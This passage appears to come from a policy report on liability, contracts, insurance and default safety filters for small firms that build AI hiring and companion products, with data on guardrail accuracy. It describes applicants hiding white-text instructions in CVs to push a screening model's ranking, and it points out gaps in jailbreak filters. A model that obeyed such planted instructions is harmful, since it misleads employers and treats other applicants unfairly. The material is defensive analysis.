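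Liability in Moffatt v. Air Canada was based on fault, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The tribunal did not have to consider who had built the chatbot, because Moffatt sued only the airline. If a five-person firm had supplied it, Air Canada could have tried to recover the money under their contract, but hardly any company would hire a lawyer over C$812. The integrator may therefore never pay for small errors, even if they affect many customers, though it might lose the contract.

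### The hiring-tool case

The American case closest to the screening tool is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says that Workday's screening software unlawfully rejected his applications for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday instead of the employers. American laws against job discrimination mainly apply to employers, employment agencies and unions, so he needed a legal basis for suing a software vendor.

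In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of their hiring authority to its software, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). The legal research service Midpage notes that she dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it discriminated intentionally. The remaining claim was disparate impact, which alleges that a practice screens out a protected group disproportionately, whatever the company intended.

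The agency ruling depended heavily on how much of the decision the software made, according to the law firm Akin. A tool that rejects applicants automatically is doing a recruiter's job, whereas one that only produces summaries is closer to office software. The screening company's tool ranks applicants and a recruiter reads the top twenty, so the software may in effect have rejected the other 180.

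In June 2026 Judge Lin ruled on an expanded complaint. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains her holding that Workday would answer for its own conduct under California's employment discrimination law, not only for its customers' conduct. She relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that covers agents with at least five employees, so the screening company would be large enough only if all five of its people counted as employees.

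She also let a disability claim continue. The plaintiffs allege that the software can treat things such as an employment gap as signs of illness. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes Workday's reply that its tools look only at qualifications and that it tests them rigorously. The screening tool could easily have the fault the plaintiffs describe, and a firm that had never run the paired-CV test could not credibly give Workday's answer.

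None of these rulings establishes that the software discriminated. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to withdraw that approval and to refuse wider group claims over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments that customers switch on and configure the tools, that Workday made none of the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the group. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a hearing on the age group is set for 9 March 2027.

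The age claim could also fail on a purely legal question, regardless of how the software works. According to HR Dive, Workday argues that federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view.

### Following one claim along the chain

A hypothetical applicant in California has an eighteen-month gap in her CV, during which she had cancer treatment. The screening tool scores her 54, and an employer with 200 staff rejects everyone who scores below 60.

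Her first difficulty is finding out that the employer used AI. There has been little litigation over such tools, and Claims Journal reports that experts say many applicants do not know when an employer uses AI. If she does find out, her most straightforward claim is against the employer, which chose the tool, set the cut-off and rejected her. The employer cannot expect to escape liability by blaming the software, and Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 expressly rules out that defence.

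She can also try to sue the screening company as the employer's agent. The company would reply, as Workday did, that the customer configured the tool and made the decision. This defense is weaker than it would be for a company that sells only summaries, because the screening company's product exists to rank people. But she would have to show that the tool gives lower scores to people with such gaps, which requires records from many applicants. A company with few assets also may not be worth suing.

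The claim will probably not extend to the model provider. The employer delegated part of its hiring to the screening tool, not to a general-purpose model that it may never have heard of. The law firm O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate?* recounts that Workday tried to claim a similar distance by comparing itself to someone who offers training on Excel and is then blamed for the spreadsheet's accounting. The argument failed at that stage, but the comparison fits a model provider much better. Product liability would not help the applicant either, because it mainly covers physical injury and damage to property. She might have a better case if the provider had marketed its model for hiring or helped to design the scoring.

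Suppose she and a hundred others settle with the employer for $2 million. The US Supreme Court held in 1981 that an employer liable under the main federal law on job discrimination has no automatic right to make others contribute to what it pays. To recover any of the money, the employer would therefore depend largely on its contract with the screening company. Even if that contract promised full repayment, a company with $300,000 could repay at most 15% of the settlement. The company might then turn to the model provider, whose contract will probably limit what it owes.

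The legal claim is likely to reach no further than the integrator, while the employer still bears most of the cost. Employers therefore have a reason to ask for the results of a paired-CV test before they buy. A large employer with its own lawyers may ask, but a care home hiring for night shifts probably will not know that the test exists.

The path would be similar in the EU, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover the applicant's loss and equality law is aimed mainly at employers. Once the high-risk rules apply, the documents the AI Act requires could make it easier to find out what the integrator had tested.

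### Bills that would move the liability

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would shift responsibility in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers for defective design or missing warnings. Deployers would take on a developer's liability mainly if they substantially modified or misused a system. The bill would also bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers. This could help the screening company in a dispute with its model provider, though the company would probably count as a developer itself in relation to the employer.

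The RISE Act, from the Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about those systems. It would leave more of the responsibility with the professionals. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in January 2027.

California has already enacted a narrower rule. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to everyone from the model provider to the deployer. Defendants may still dispute causation and fault, so the rule does not determine how courts divide damages among them.

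### Insurance for small firms

A small integrator could buy insurance to protect itself and anyone its product harms, but ordinary business policies fit AI products badly. A general liability policy typically covers physical injury and property damage, which would suit the companion firm, but it usually does not cover discrimination. Employment practices insurance does, but it is designed for claims by a company's own staff and job applicants, and the people the screening tool ranks are applying to other companies. Professional liability insurance for technology companies is the closest fit, although it may also exclude discrimination.

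Insurers have also begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms used by many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. One removes cover for physical injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. With that exclusion in its policy, the companion firm would have no cover for its most serious liability risk. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to almost any claim arising from the use or development of AI. A company whose only product is an AI hiring tool would have very little cover under such a policy.

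Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began to offer a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla first assesses the system so that it can measure any later fall in accuracy, say from 95% to 85%. Shavell thought insurers must be able to verify a firm's precautions if insurance is to encourage care, and this assessment partly solves that problem. But a policy of this kind might not cover a hiring tool that was unfair from the start, because the tool would not have got worse.

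A start-up's insurance may also have ended before anyone makes a claim. Professional liability policies usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force. The Product Liability Directive generally lets an injured person sue for up to ten years after a product goes on sale, or up to 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. A start-up that closes after three years will normally have stopped paying premiums, so a later claimant may have neither a company nor an insurer to claim against. The Directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such cases but does not require them to. It requires the Commission to report on the availability of product liability insurance, with the first report due by 9 December 2030.

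## What model providers require, supply and switch on by default

An integrator must accept its model provider's contract before it can use the model. For the screening company, that contract may already require more than the AI Act, whose duties for hiring tools do not begin until December 2027. The provider also decides which safeguards are on by default and which ones the customer has to find and switch on.

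### What customers may do with the model

Providers list forbidden and restricted uses in a usage policy. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, customers may not use its models to promote suicide, harass people or break into computer systems. They also may not automate high-stakes actions in employment, housing, credit and similar areas without human review.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific about hiring and lists screening, ranking and rejecting candidates among its high-risk uses. Before anyone acts on the model's recommendation, a person with relevant training or experience must meaningfully review it and have the authority to change it. Applicants must also be told that AI played a part. These requirements now apply to anyone who uses the model for such a recommendation, in a version that the archive service ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026.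 Under a 2025 update, the high-risk requirements applied only to outputs that consumers see, so a company selling to employers could have argued that it was exempt.

The way employers use the screening tool probably breaks this rule. If a recruiter reads only the top twenty of two hundred CVs, nobody has reviewed the 180 rejections. To comply, the recruiter would have to review those too, which would use up much of the time the tool saves. The company could instead remove the scores, since Anthropic exempts summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation. Colorado's law allows the same workaround, with the same weakness.

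OpenAI does not define human review, so it is unclear whether glancing at a list of applicants and clicking "reject all" counts. It also bars customers from evaluating people on their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data". Scoring applicants on years of experience is probably allowed, but a team spirit score inferred from their hobbies might not be.

Providers can hardly check any of this, because the review is done by the employer. Anthropic's policy formally covers the end users of products built on its models, but a recruiter may never have heard of Anthropic. The screening company therefore has to require the review and the notice to applicants in its contract with each employer. Neither policy requires the paired-CV test, but Anthropic's bans discriminatory practices, so an unfair tool could breach it without anyone at the screening company knowing.

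The companion firm faces more outright bans. Anthropic bans erotic chats and requires every consumer chatbot to disclose that it is AI, at the start of each session or in the interface. OpenAI bans sexual or violent roleplay involving minors. It also forbids exposing minors to graphic material on self-harm or encouraging them to diet unhealthily. Anthropic has additional guidelines for products that serve minors.

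Some provider terms could hinder safety work. OpenAI allows model evaluation in general but bans "unsolicited safety testing" without defining the term. A companion firm that sends its own chatbot five hundred messages about suicide is probably doing what OpenAI would want, but it might reasonably ask first. Anthropic forbids customers to train an AI model on its outputs without permission, so the screening company would need permission before using old summaries to train a small program that spots invented qualifications. OpenAI's ban on such training is narrower and covers only models meant to replace its own models or services.

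#### From approval to monitoring

OpenAI used to check products before their release, a procedure listed in its changelog as "App Review" in March 2022. That October it stopped making developers wait for approval after applying, and in November it replaced registration with monitoring. It still requires services that resell direct access to its models to get prior approval, but not companies that only build products on those models.

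Reviewing each product would be very expensive with millions of developers. But the change removed the only point at which a provider would have learned that a customer was building a hiring tool and could have asked how the customer had tested it. Monitoring works better for the banned uses, because a request to score a CV doesn't look suspicious the way a request for malware does.

### Who pays when someone sues

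The standard contracts leave most of the responsibility for a product with the integrator. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer solely responsible for its use of the outputs and for judging whether they are accurate and appropriate. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also make the customer responsible for evaluating the outputs, and require it to warn its users that factual statements in them may be false. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers who rent a model through Amazon's cloud are responsible for what they and their users put in and for what the model generates.

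OpenAI and Anthropic normally limit their liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas's copy of OpenAI's agreement, dated 1 January 2026, still has this cap. If the screening company had to repay an employer's $2 million settlement and had paid the provider $18,000 that year, it could recover at most $18,000, or 0.9% of the settlement, even if a fault in the model caused half of the harm. It might recover nothing, because both providers also exclude indirect losses and could argue that the settlement is an indirect loss.

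Both providers do offer an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's costs if an outsider sues it, but only for intellectual property claims such as copyright. They attach several conditions:

- In OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the promise lapses if the customer disabled, ignored or did not use a relevant safety feature.
- It also lapses if the customer used the output in combination with products that OpenAI did not supply. Read literally, this could exclude almost every integrator, because building a product means combining the output with other software.
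- Anthropic has a similar exclusion, but only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination.

Customers indemnify the providers in return, and these indemnities matter more for the harms in question. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers must cover its costs for any claim related to their applications. If rejected applicants sued both companies, the screening company would have to pay OpenAI's legal fees and damages as well as its own. Anthropic's customers must pay for claims about a breach of the usage policy or about "inputs", a term that would include the applicants' CVs. The 12-month cap does not apply to either indemnity.

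These indemnities protect providers well only if the integrator can afford to pay, so providers still have some financial reason to care what their smallest customers do.

Larger customers can get better terms. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that vendors offer higher liability caps with their more expensive enterprise plans. Mack argues in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* that vendors are allocating risk well before formal regulation takes effect, often in their own interest. The OpenAI and Anthropic terms match this, although both companies make concessions on copyright, an issue customers' lawyers pressed early.

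A company that downloads a model has even less recourse against the provider. Meta supplied its Llama 4 models in 2025 "as is", without a warranty, and its licence requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the models. The licence also comes with a usage policy, but Meta can hardly enforce it because it doesn't see the requests users send to the models they download.

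#### A promise that depends on safeguards

Microsoft ties its copyright promise to specific precautions. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft (2024) defends a commercial customer against copyright claims over AI output and pays any judgment or settlement, provided the customer has used the built-in guardrails and filters. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* spells out what this means for a company that builds a text product on the Azure OpenAI service:

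1. It adds an instruction to its system prompt that tells the model not to infringe copyright.
2. It tests its product for the reproduction of other people's content and deals with any significant copying.
3. It keeps a report of the results and of what it changed.
4. For writing assistance and other open-ended text generation, it sets the filters for protected text and for jailbreaks to block. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.
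5. If someone sues, it gives Microsoft the report and shows that it met every requirement.

When Microsoft adds a requirement for an existing service, customers normally have six months to comply. If the filter flags text after users have already seen it, that text is not covered.

This arrangement meets Shavell's condition for insurance that encourages care, because the firm must keep proof of what it did. The filters are also on by default, so a small company loses its cover only if it changes the defaults or neglects the prompt and the test. A test report is a modest demand for a five-person company, although the company must do the testing itself, using guidance that Microsoft publishes.

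Providers could use the same method for hiring tools, by sharing the cost of discrimination claims with any customer that had run a paired-CV test, corrected large differences and kept the report. Their contracts don't offer this. Copyright claims are a direct risk to the provider because they may concern its training data, whereas a rejected applicant will probably sue the employer or the screening company. The cost of covering discrimination claims would also be harder to estimate, because an unfair ranking is harder to identify than a copied paragraph.

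### The tools on offer

Most of the tools that providers supply check the content of a text. They differ mainly in who has to run them.

| Tool | What it checks | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Whether the model should decline a request | Provider, inside the model |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Text and images for harms such as hate, violence and self-harm | OpenAI, each time the integrator's software asks |
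| Filters on Google's and Microsoft's services | Prompts and outputs for similar harms, and jailbreaks | Google or Microsoft, at a level the integrator can set |
| Grounding checks from Amazon and Microsoft | Whether a source document supports the model's answer | Amazon or Microsoft, once the integrator has set them up |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | Prompts and outputs against a list of hazards | Integrator or its host |
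| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Text against a policy that the integrator writes | Integrator or its host |
| User identifiers | Nothing on their own; they link requests to one user | Integrator sends them, provider uses them |
| Test guidance and tools | The finished product, for whatever the integrator chooses to measure | Integrator |

Llama Guard gives an integrator a ready-made list of hazards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, instead classifies each text according to a policy the integrator writes. The companion firm could describe the hints of suicidal thinking it wants to catch, if it knew enough to write a good policy. The firm would also need hardware to run the filter, or a host to run it.

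A user identifier is a code that stands for one user without revealing a name. If someone repeatedly asks the companion app for instructions on making weapons, the provider can link the requests to one user and tell the firm which account to close. Without the code, the provider can't tell the app's users apart and may have to restrict the whole app.

The filters also rate text differently. On Google's API for developers, its *Safety settings* block text based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. Google's example compares two sentences, one about a robot that punched someone and one about a robot that "slashed me up". The first might get the higher probability even though the second describes something worse. On Google Cloud, the API considers both probability and severity by default, while the web console settings use only probability. Microsoft's filters rate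 severity.

### What is on by default

The following table shows the position in December 2026.

| Service | On without any action | Integrator has to add | What the integrator can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Refusals; monitoring for violations | Moderation calls, user identifiers | Nothing in the refusals or monitoring, unless OpenAI approves an exception |
| Anthropic API | Refusals; monitoring; real-time blocking of some content | AI disclosure, human review, any extra filters | Real-time blocking in some fields, after verification by Anthropic |
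| Google Gemini API | Refusals; fixed blocks for core harms such as child abuse | Filters for harassment, hate, sexual and dangerous content, and jailbreaks | All the added filters, but not the fixed blocks |
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI | Refusals; filters for hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, jailbreaks and copied text or code | Grounding checks, stricter thresholds | All the default filters |
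| AWS Bedrock | Refusals of the chosen model; possible automated abuse detection | Further filters, grounding checks | All the added filters |
| Llama, downloaded | Refusals | All filters and monitoring | Everything, including the refusals |

Google's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and every later model. An earlier copy of Google's settings page listed the default for all categories as "Block some", which stopped content with a medium or high probability of harm. A company that used the old default and moved to a newer model without choosing its own settings would have lost those filters. The fixed protections remain, and Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms they address.

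Google's *Safety and content filters*, the guide for Google Cloud, could easily mislead a small team about whether the filters are on by default. It lists the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models as off, but its later instructions for sending a request directly still label "block medium and above" as the default. A programmer who read only those instructions would believe the filters were running.

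By contrast, Microsoft's filters on Azure OpenAI block hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm of medium severity or higher, in both prompts and outputs. For many other companies' models on Azure, Microsoft applies the same threshold to text by default, but it offers no filtering for certain types of model. An integrator that switches to another model on Azure should therefore check whether the filters cover it.

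Microsoft trained and tested its main text filters in eight languages: Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. It warns that quality may vary in other languages and asks customers to do their own tests. A companion app conversation in Polish or Tagalog would be outside the eight tested languages.

#### When a user mentions self-harm

At its default setting, Azure's filter would let through to the model many of the messages that matter most to the companion firm. For example, Microsoft gives a low severity rating, below the blocking threshold, to a message from someone who has had thoughts of self-harm since a friend's suicide and asks for advice. This seems right, since blocking a plea for help would be cruel, but the filter does nothing to make sure the model responds well.

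A request for methods of self-harm would reach the threshold. The service then returns an error to the firm's software. If the programmers planned for that error, the app can show a crisis line number; otherwise, a suicidal user may see "Something went wrong". California's SB 243 requires a protocol for this situation, but the filter supplies only a signal that the firm could use in one.

### The hiring tool's uncovered hazards

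None of the defaults detects an unfair ranking. Microsoft's medium-severity examples for Azure's "hate and fairness" category include a statement that old people should not be hired, so the filter should block that statement in a CV summary. But the output "54 out of 100" would pass because it contains no insult, even if the same CV had scored 71 with a younger applicant's dates.

The defaults also miss invented qualifications, but an optional grounding check would help. It compares a summary with the CV and can flag a certificate that the CV does not mention. It might also catch the claim that a woman with six years as a manager has no management experience, because the CV contradicts it. If the summary left those years out and was otherwise accurate, the check would have nothing to flag. The company would still need a person to compare some summaries with the original CVs.

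Applicants can also try to influence the model, for example by hiding an instruction in white text to rank their CV first. Azure's default jailbreak filter looks for attacks in users' prompts and might miss an instruction inside an uploaded document. Google's jailbreak filter is off by default. The company could reduce the problem by converting each CV to plain text and searching it for instructions, but only if it anticipated the risk.

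A filter can itself cause an unfair result. Suppose an applicant describes in detail their work on a suicide helpline, or a former police officer lists investigations into child abuse. A filter could block the request by mistake, and Google and Microsoft would both return an error instead of a summary. If the screening software treats a missing score as zero, the applicant drops to the bottom of the list because of relevant experience. On Google Cloud, a fixed filter can also block output that contains sensitive personal information, which CVs often include. The company should send every blocked CV to a recruiter and count how often this happens.

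A filter cannot control whether anyone reads the lower-ranked CVs. The screening company could design its software to enforce the review that its provider's policy requires, for example by blocking rejection letters until a recruiter has opened the CVs. That would inconvenience its customers, and a competitor might leave the restriction out.

### Detection, suspension and appeal

Providers look for violations by monitoring what passes through their servers. OpenAI said in 2022 that it used both automated and manual methods. Amazon Bedrock customers must follow both AWS's rules and those of the company that made the model. AWS may use automated detection to enforce both sets, and it reserves the right to store or review inputs and outputs in limited circumstances. Anthropic can also ask customers for information to verify their identity and how they use its models, which might help it identify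 an unfair hiring tool that it could not detect from traffic alone.

If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer or slow, limit, suspend or end the customer's access. When the problem is a single user, OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets OpenAI first ask the customer to suspend that user's account. OpenAI can also cut off the whole company, as it did with a toy maker in 2025. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice beforehand, but may act without notice where reasonably necessary. It also promises to try to keep a suspension narrow and to help restore access once it confirms that the customer has fixed the problem.

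A customer can appeal if it thinks OpenAI has made a mistake. OpenAI says it will "work to make things right", but its usage policies set no deadline for an answer. Anthropic says it will make reasonable efforts to restore access as soon as reasonably possible once the customer resolves the cause, and it accepts no liability for losses from a suspension. If the two sides still disagree, they must try to settle the dispute informally for 45 days before either can go to arbitration. Arbitration takes place in Dublin for European customers and in San Francisco for most others.

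Losing access to a model for 45 days could put a five-person company with one product out of business. A small customer may also have only a form to fill in, whereas a large one can call its account manager. The threat of suspension therefore gives small integrators a strong reason to avoid anything a provider's monitoring might flag, but much less reason to avoid unfair scores, which monitoring is unlikely to detect.

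Providers can also end a contract when the customer has done nothing wrong. Anthropic may do so with any customer on 30 days' notice. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the company must email customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and they then have five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that only changed how the model scores CVs would probably not count. The screening company would be wise to have a second model ready, but it would have to run all its tests on that model too.

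### Why providers leave choices to developers

Google says it leaves its filters off because its newer models are safe enough by themselves and their normal behaviour suits most uses. It also points out that developers need different settings. The maker of a violent video game, for instance, may want dialogue that a filter would class as dangerous. A strict default would constantly interrupt such products, and it could block legitimate CVs in the screening tool.

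Other providers stress that responsibility is shared. Anthropic concedes in a help page for developers, *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API*, that its safety features are "not failsafe", and it calls its partners a second line of defence. AWS says the models on Bedrock have built-in safety mechanisms and suggests that customers add systems to catch problematic inputs early. OpenAI wants to give customers as much control as possible within its rules. These positions are sensible if the customer has someone who knows which controls to use. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety depends on context also supports them.

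Small firms would probably switch safety filters off more readily than they switch them on, even if they don't keep defaults in general. Programmers are most likely to change the settings that cause visible trouble. A filter that blocks a customer's request produces a complaint the same day, whereas one that is off may cause no complaint for months. The objection that many small firms will keep whatever they are given has some support, since people often stay with defaults. Automatic enrolment in pension schemes, for example, raises participation largely because most employees never opt out. But programmers, unlike most of those employees, change settings as part of their job.

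Google's advice also encourages firms to leave the filters off. It tells developers to adjust the settings only if their application consistently requires it, so a small team that follows the advice will leave them unchanged. Google could help show whether developers keep defaults out of inertia by publishing how many customers changed the old default, how many have changed the new one, and how large those customers are. Without such figures, the evidence has to come from what outsiders find in finished products.

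Even so, leaving a filter off by default is the worse error, because a small firm that does not know the filter exists will not turn it on, while a large firm can relax an overly strict one in minutes. This favours Microsoft's approach for general consumer products such as the companion app, but makes little difference to the screening tool.

To set better defaults for hiring tools, a provider would have to know what its customers are building. It could ask new customers and, if the answer is recruitment, switch on a grounding check, supply a set of paired CVs and require a contact person for complaints. OpenAI had part of the process this would need when it still registered applications. But a provider that offered special safeguards for recruitment would find it hard to claim Colorado's exemption for suppliers who do not know about such a use, or the AI Act's opt-out for those who exclude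 it.

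## Experiments on safety filters and fine-tuning

A safety filter can miss harmful messages or block harmless ones even when it is switched on. Researchers count both errors by running the filter on labelled texts and comparing its results with the labels. They use similar tests to measure how a new system prompt or fine-tuning changes a model's refusals. Some of this work is about deliberate attacks, but much of it applies to well-meaning companies making ordinary changes.

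### How much the filters catch

The share of harmful texts that a filter flags is its recall, and the share of harmless texts that it flags is its false-positive rate. A filter that flagged everything would have perfect recall, so both figures matter. Many studies report a single score, F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the filter's flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

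With a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%, for example, F1 is 53%.

*Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 filters on texts from eight fields. For each of over 1,000 rules collected from more than 150 real policies, language models wrote texts that broke the rule and similar texts that did not. The rules for human resources, for example, cover discriminatory hiring. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built a comparable test from AI laws and official guidelines in 13 language settings, with texts written directly in each language.

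| Filter | Harmful human resources texts caught | Harmful finance texts caught | Simple harmful requests caught, 13 language settings | Simple harmless requests flagged, 13 language settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 3–6% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0–3% | 0% | – | – |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 40–43% | 53% | – | – |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 24–28% | 61% | 30% | 4% |
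| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 87–89% | 86% | – | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (OpenAI) | – | – | 94% | 27% |

The human resources and finance figures come from Kang and colleagues, and the figures for 13 language settings come from Zhao and colleagues. A dash means the study did not include the filter.

OpenAI's and Microsoft's filters scored so low partly because they are built to detect content such as hate, violence and self-harm, and most misconduct in an office or a bank falls outside those categories. But they also did badly on social media texts, which are closer to their purpose. Microsoft's Azure filter caught 11–13% of the harmful texts and OpenAI's caught 14–18%, while WildGuard, an open filter from the Allen Institute for AI, caught 85–88%.

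Granite Guardian had high recall, but its F1 and recall imply that it also flagged roughly a third of the harmless human resources texts. This is only an estimate from average scores. The harmless texts were deliberately similar to the harmful ones, so ordinary office messages would probably cause fewer false alarms.

#### Specialist language

Technical terms can hide a harmful request from a general filter. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value placed on an asset to allow for risk, so someone who asks how to obscure large haircuts may want to mislead investors. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on 2,275 items of this kind from finance, medicine and law. On users' requests, OpenAI's filter had an F1 score of 0.5%, Azure's 14.1% and Llama Guard 3 71.1%. The team's own filter scored 93.3%, but largely the same process produced its training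 data and the test items.

Some of the labels are also debatable. One request labelled harmful asks how to make a risk-free profit by betting with several bookmakers at once. Even according to the accompanying explanation, such betting isn't always illegal, so letting the request through hardly counts as a failure of the filter.

A specialist filter may need a general one beside it. *FinGuard* (2026) describes a filter trained on financial rules. Its F1 was 82–96% across five categories, including money laundering and lending fraud, compared with 76–81% for a general model with 397 billion parameters. On general safety tests, however, FinGuard scored 81–82%, while the best general filter in the comparison scored 85–87%.

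An integrator could instead write its own rules for gpt-oss-safeguard, but that filter does worse on subtle texts. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, its recall fell from 94% on simple requests to 72% on requests disguised as professional inquiries, and to 44% on harmful answers. A small firm might get worse results, because the researchers gave the filter the exact rule each text might break. Some of the errors are also debatable, since human annotators agreed with the test's labels only 81.6% of the time.

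#### Filters a small team might build

A small team might ask a general chat model whether each message is safe. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that general-purpose models wrongly flagged 32.9% of harmless texts on average. Four dedicated filters raised fewer false alarms but could miss more harm outside the categories they were built for.

Adding a filter toolkit does not guarantee an improvement. In *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a small downloadable model blocked 69% of harmful prompts on its own, whereas NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit blocked 52%. The researchers' own combination of checks blocked 88% of harmful prompts and let through 89.5% of harmless ones.

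Scores on published test sets may be too optimistic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the filter Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of newly written ones. The filter may have learned the style of the public prompts or seen some of them in training. The new set had only 145 prompts, but a 57-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. A small firm could learn more about its product by testing it on fifty prompts of its own than by relying on a filter's published score.

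### Filters in other languages

Tagalog is not one of the eight languages in which Microsoft tested Azure's main text filters. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a test of seven Southeast Asian languages. People fluent in English and the target language corrected machine translations of 600 English items, so the comparison covers the same content in each language.

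| Commercial filter | English | Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 88.0 | 78.3 |
| LakeraGuard | 82.4 | 72.6 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 74.5 |
| Google Model Armor | 79.1 | 72.5 |

The score summarises a filter's precision and recall over every cut-off, the level of suspicion at which it flags a text. Guessing would score about 50, because the set was balanced between harmful and harmless items. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest languages.

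On requests for content that breaks local taboos or spreads misinformation about them, the average score was about 36 points lower than on the 600 general items. The drop was almost the same in English, so translation was not the only problem, and a filter can miss the harm even in a language it processes well.

OpenAI's filter does much better here than in the test by Zhao and colleagues. The two tests used different content, but the cut-off probably matters too, because a filter can rank texts well and still flag too few. Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, a filter from Google, had their best F1 at a cut-off of about 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5. An integrator whose filter returns a score could therefore lower the cut-off if it can tolerate more false alarms.

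Llama Guard 3 also misclassified more than 99% of cases in which a harmless request received a harmful answer. This is a serious weakness for the companion firm, because its chatbot may give a harmful reply to a lonely teenager's innocent message.

The models' own refusals seem to vary less by language. A joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), found that safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though the gap depended on the type of harm.

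### Why rare harms produce many false alarms

Suppose the companion app handles 1,000,000 messages a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,880 | 979,120 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 20,880 flags are right, or about 4%. The general formula, for a share *p* of harmful messages, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, is:

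Precision = *p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

On a test set where half the prompts are harmful, the same filter would have a precision of 98%. Test sets often contain a far higher share of harmful prompts than a real product receives. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with the filter maker NVIDIA, used one set with 200 unsafe prompts out of 450. Another of its sets came from a public chatbot, and about 7% of those prompts were toxic. At 7%, the filter would have a precision of 77%.

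The problem also occurs with images. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images and calculated that if 1% of images were synthetic, nine in ten alerts from one combined detector would be false.

Improving recall raises precision only slightly. If the companion firm's filter caught 95% of harmful messages instead of 90%, it would find 50 more, while halving its false-positive rate would remove 9,990 false alarms. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct.

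At thirty seconds per message, reading all the flagged messages would take 174 hours a month, more than one full-time job in a company of five. The firm could run a second filter on the flagged messages. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about two-thirds of the messages flagged by both filters would be harmful, though together they would catch only 810 harmful messages. Real filters often misclassify the same texts, so the gain would probably be smaller.

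The app's response to a flag matters as much as the filter. Showing a crisis line number to 19,980 people who don't need it is a small nuisance, but blocking their messages or closing their accounts would drive many of them away. Artificial Analysis similarly advises choosing a filter based on which kind of error harms the product less, and notes that each check adds delay and cost to every request.

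For the screening company, a 2% false-positive rate would mean about four wrongly blocked CVs for every job with two hundred applicants.

### What a system prompt changes

Rewriting the system prompt is the cheapest safety measure an integrator has. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested eight families of system prompts, each at three levels of clarity, on 13 models. They kept the users' requests the same and asked whether a prompt made a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or just more likely to refuse.

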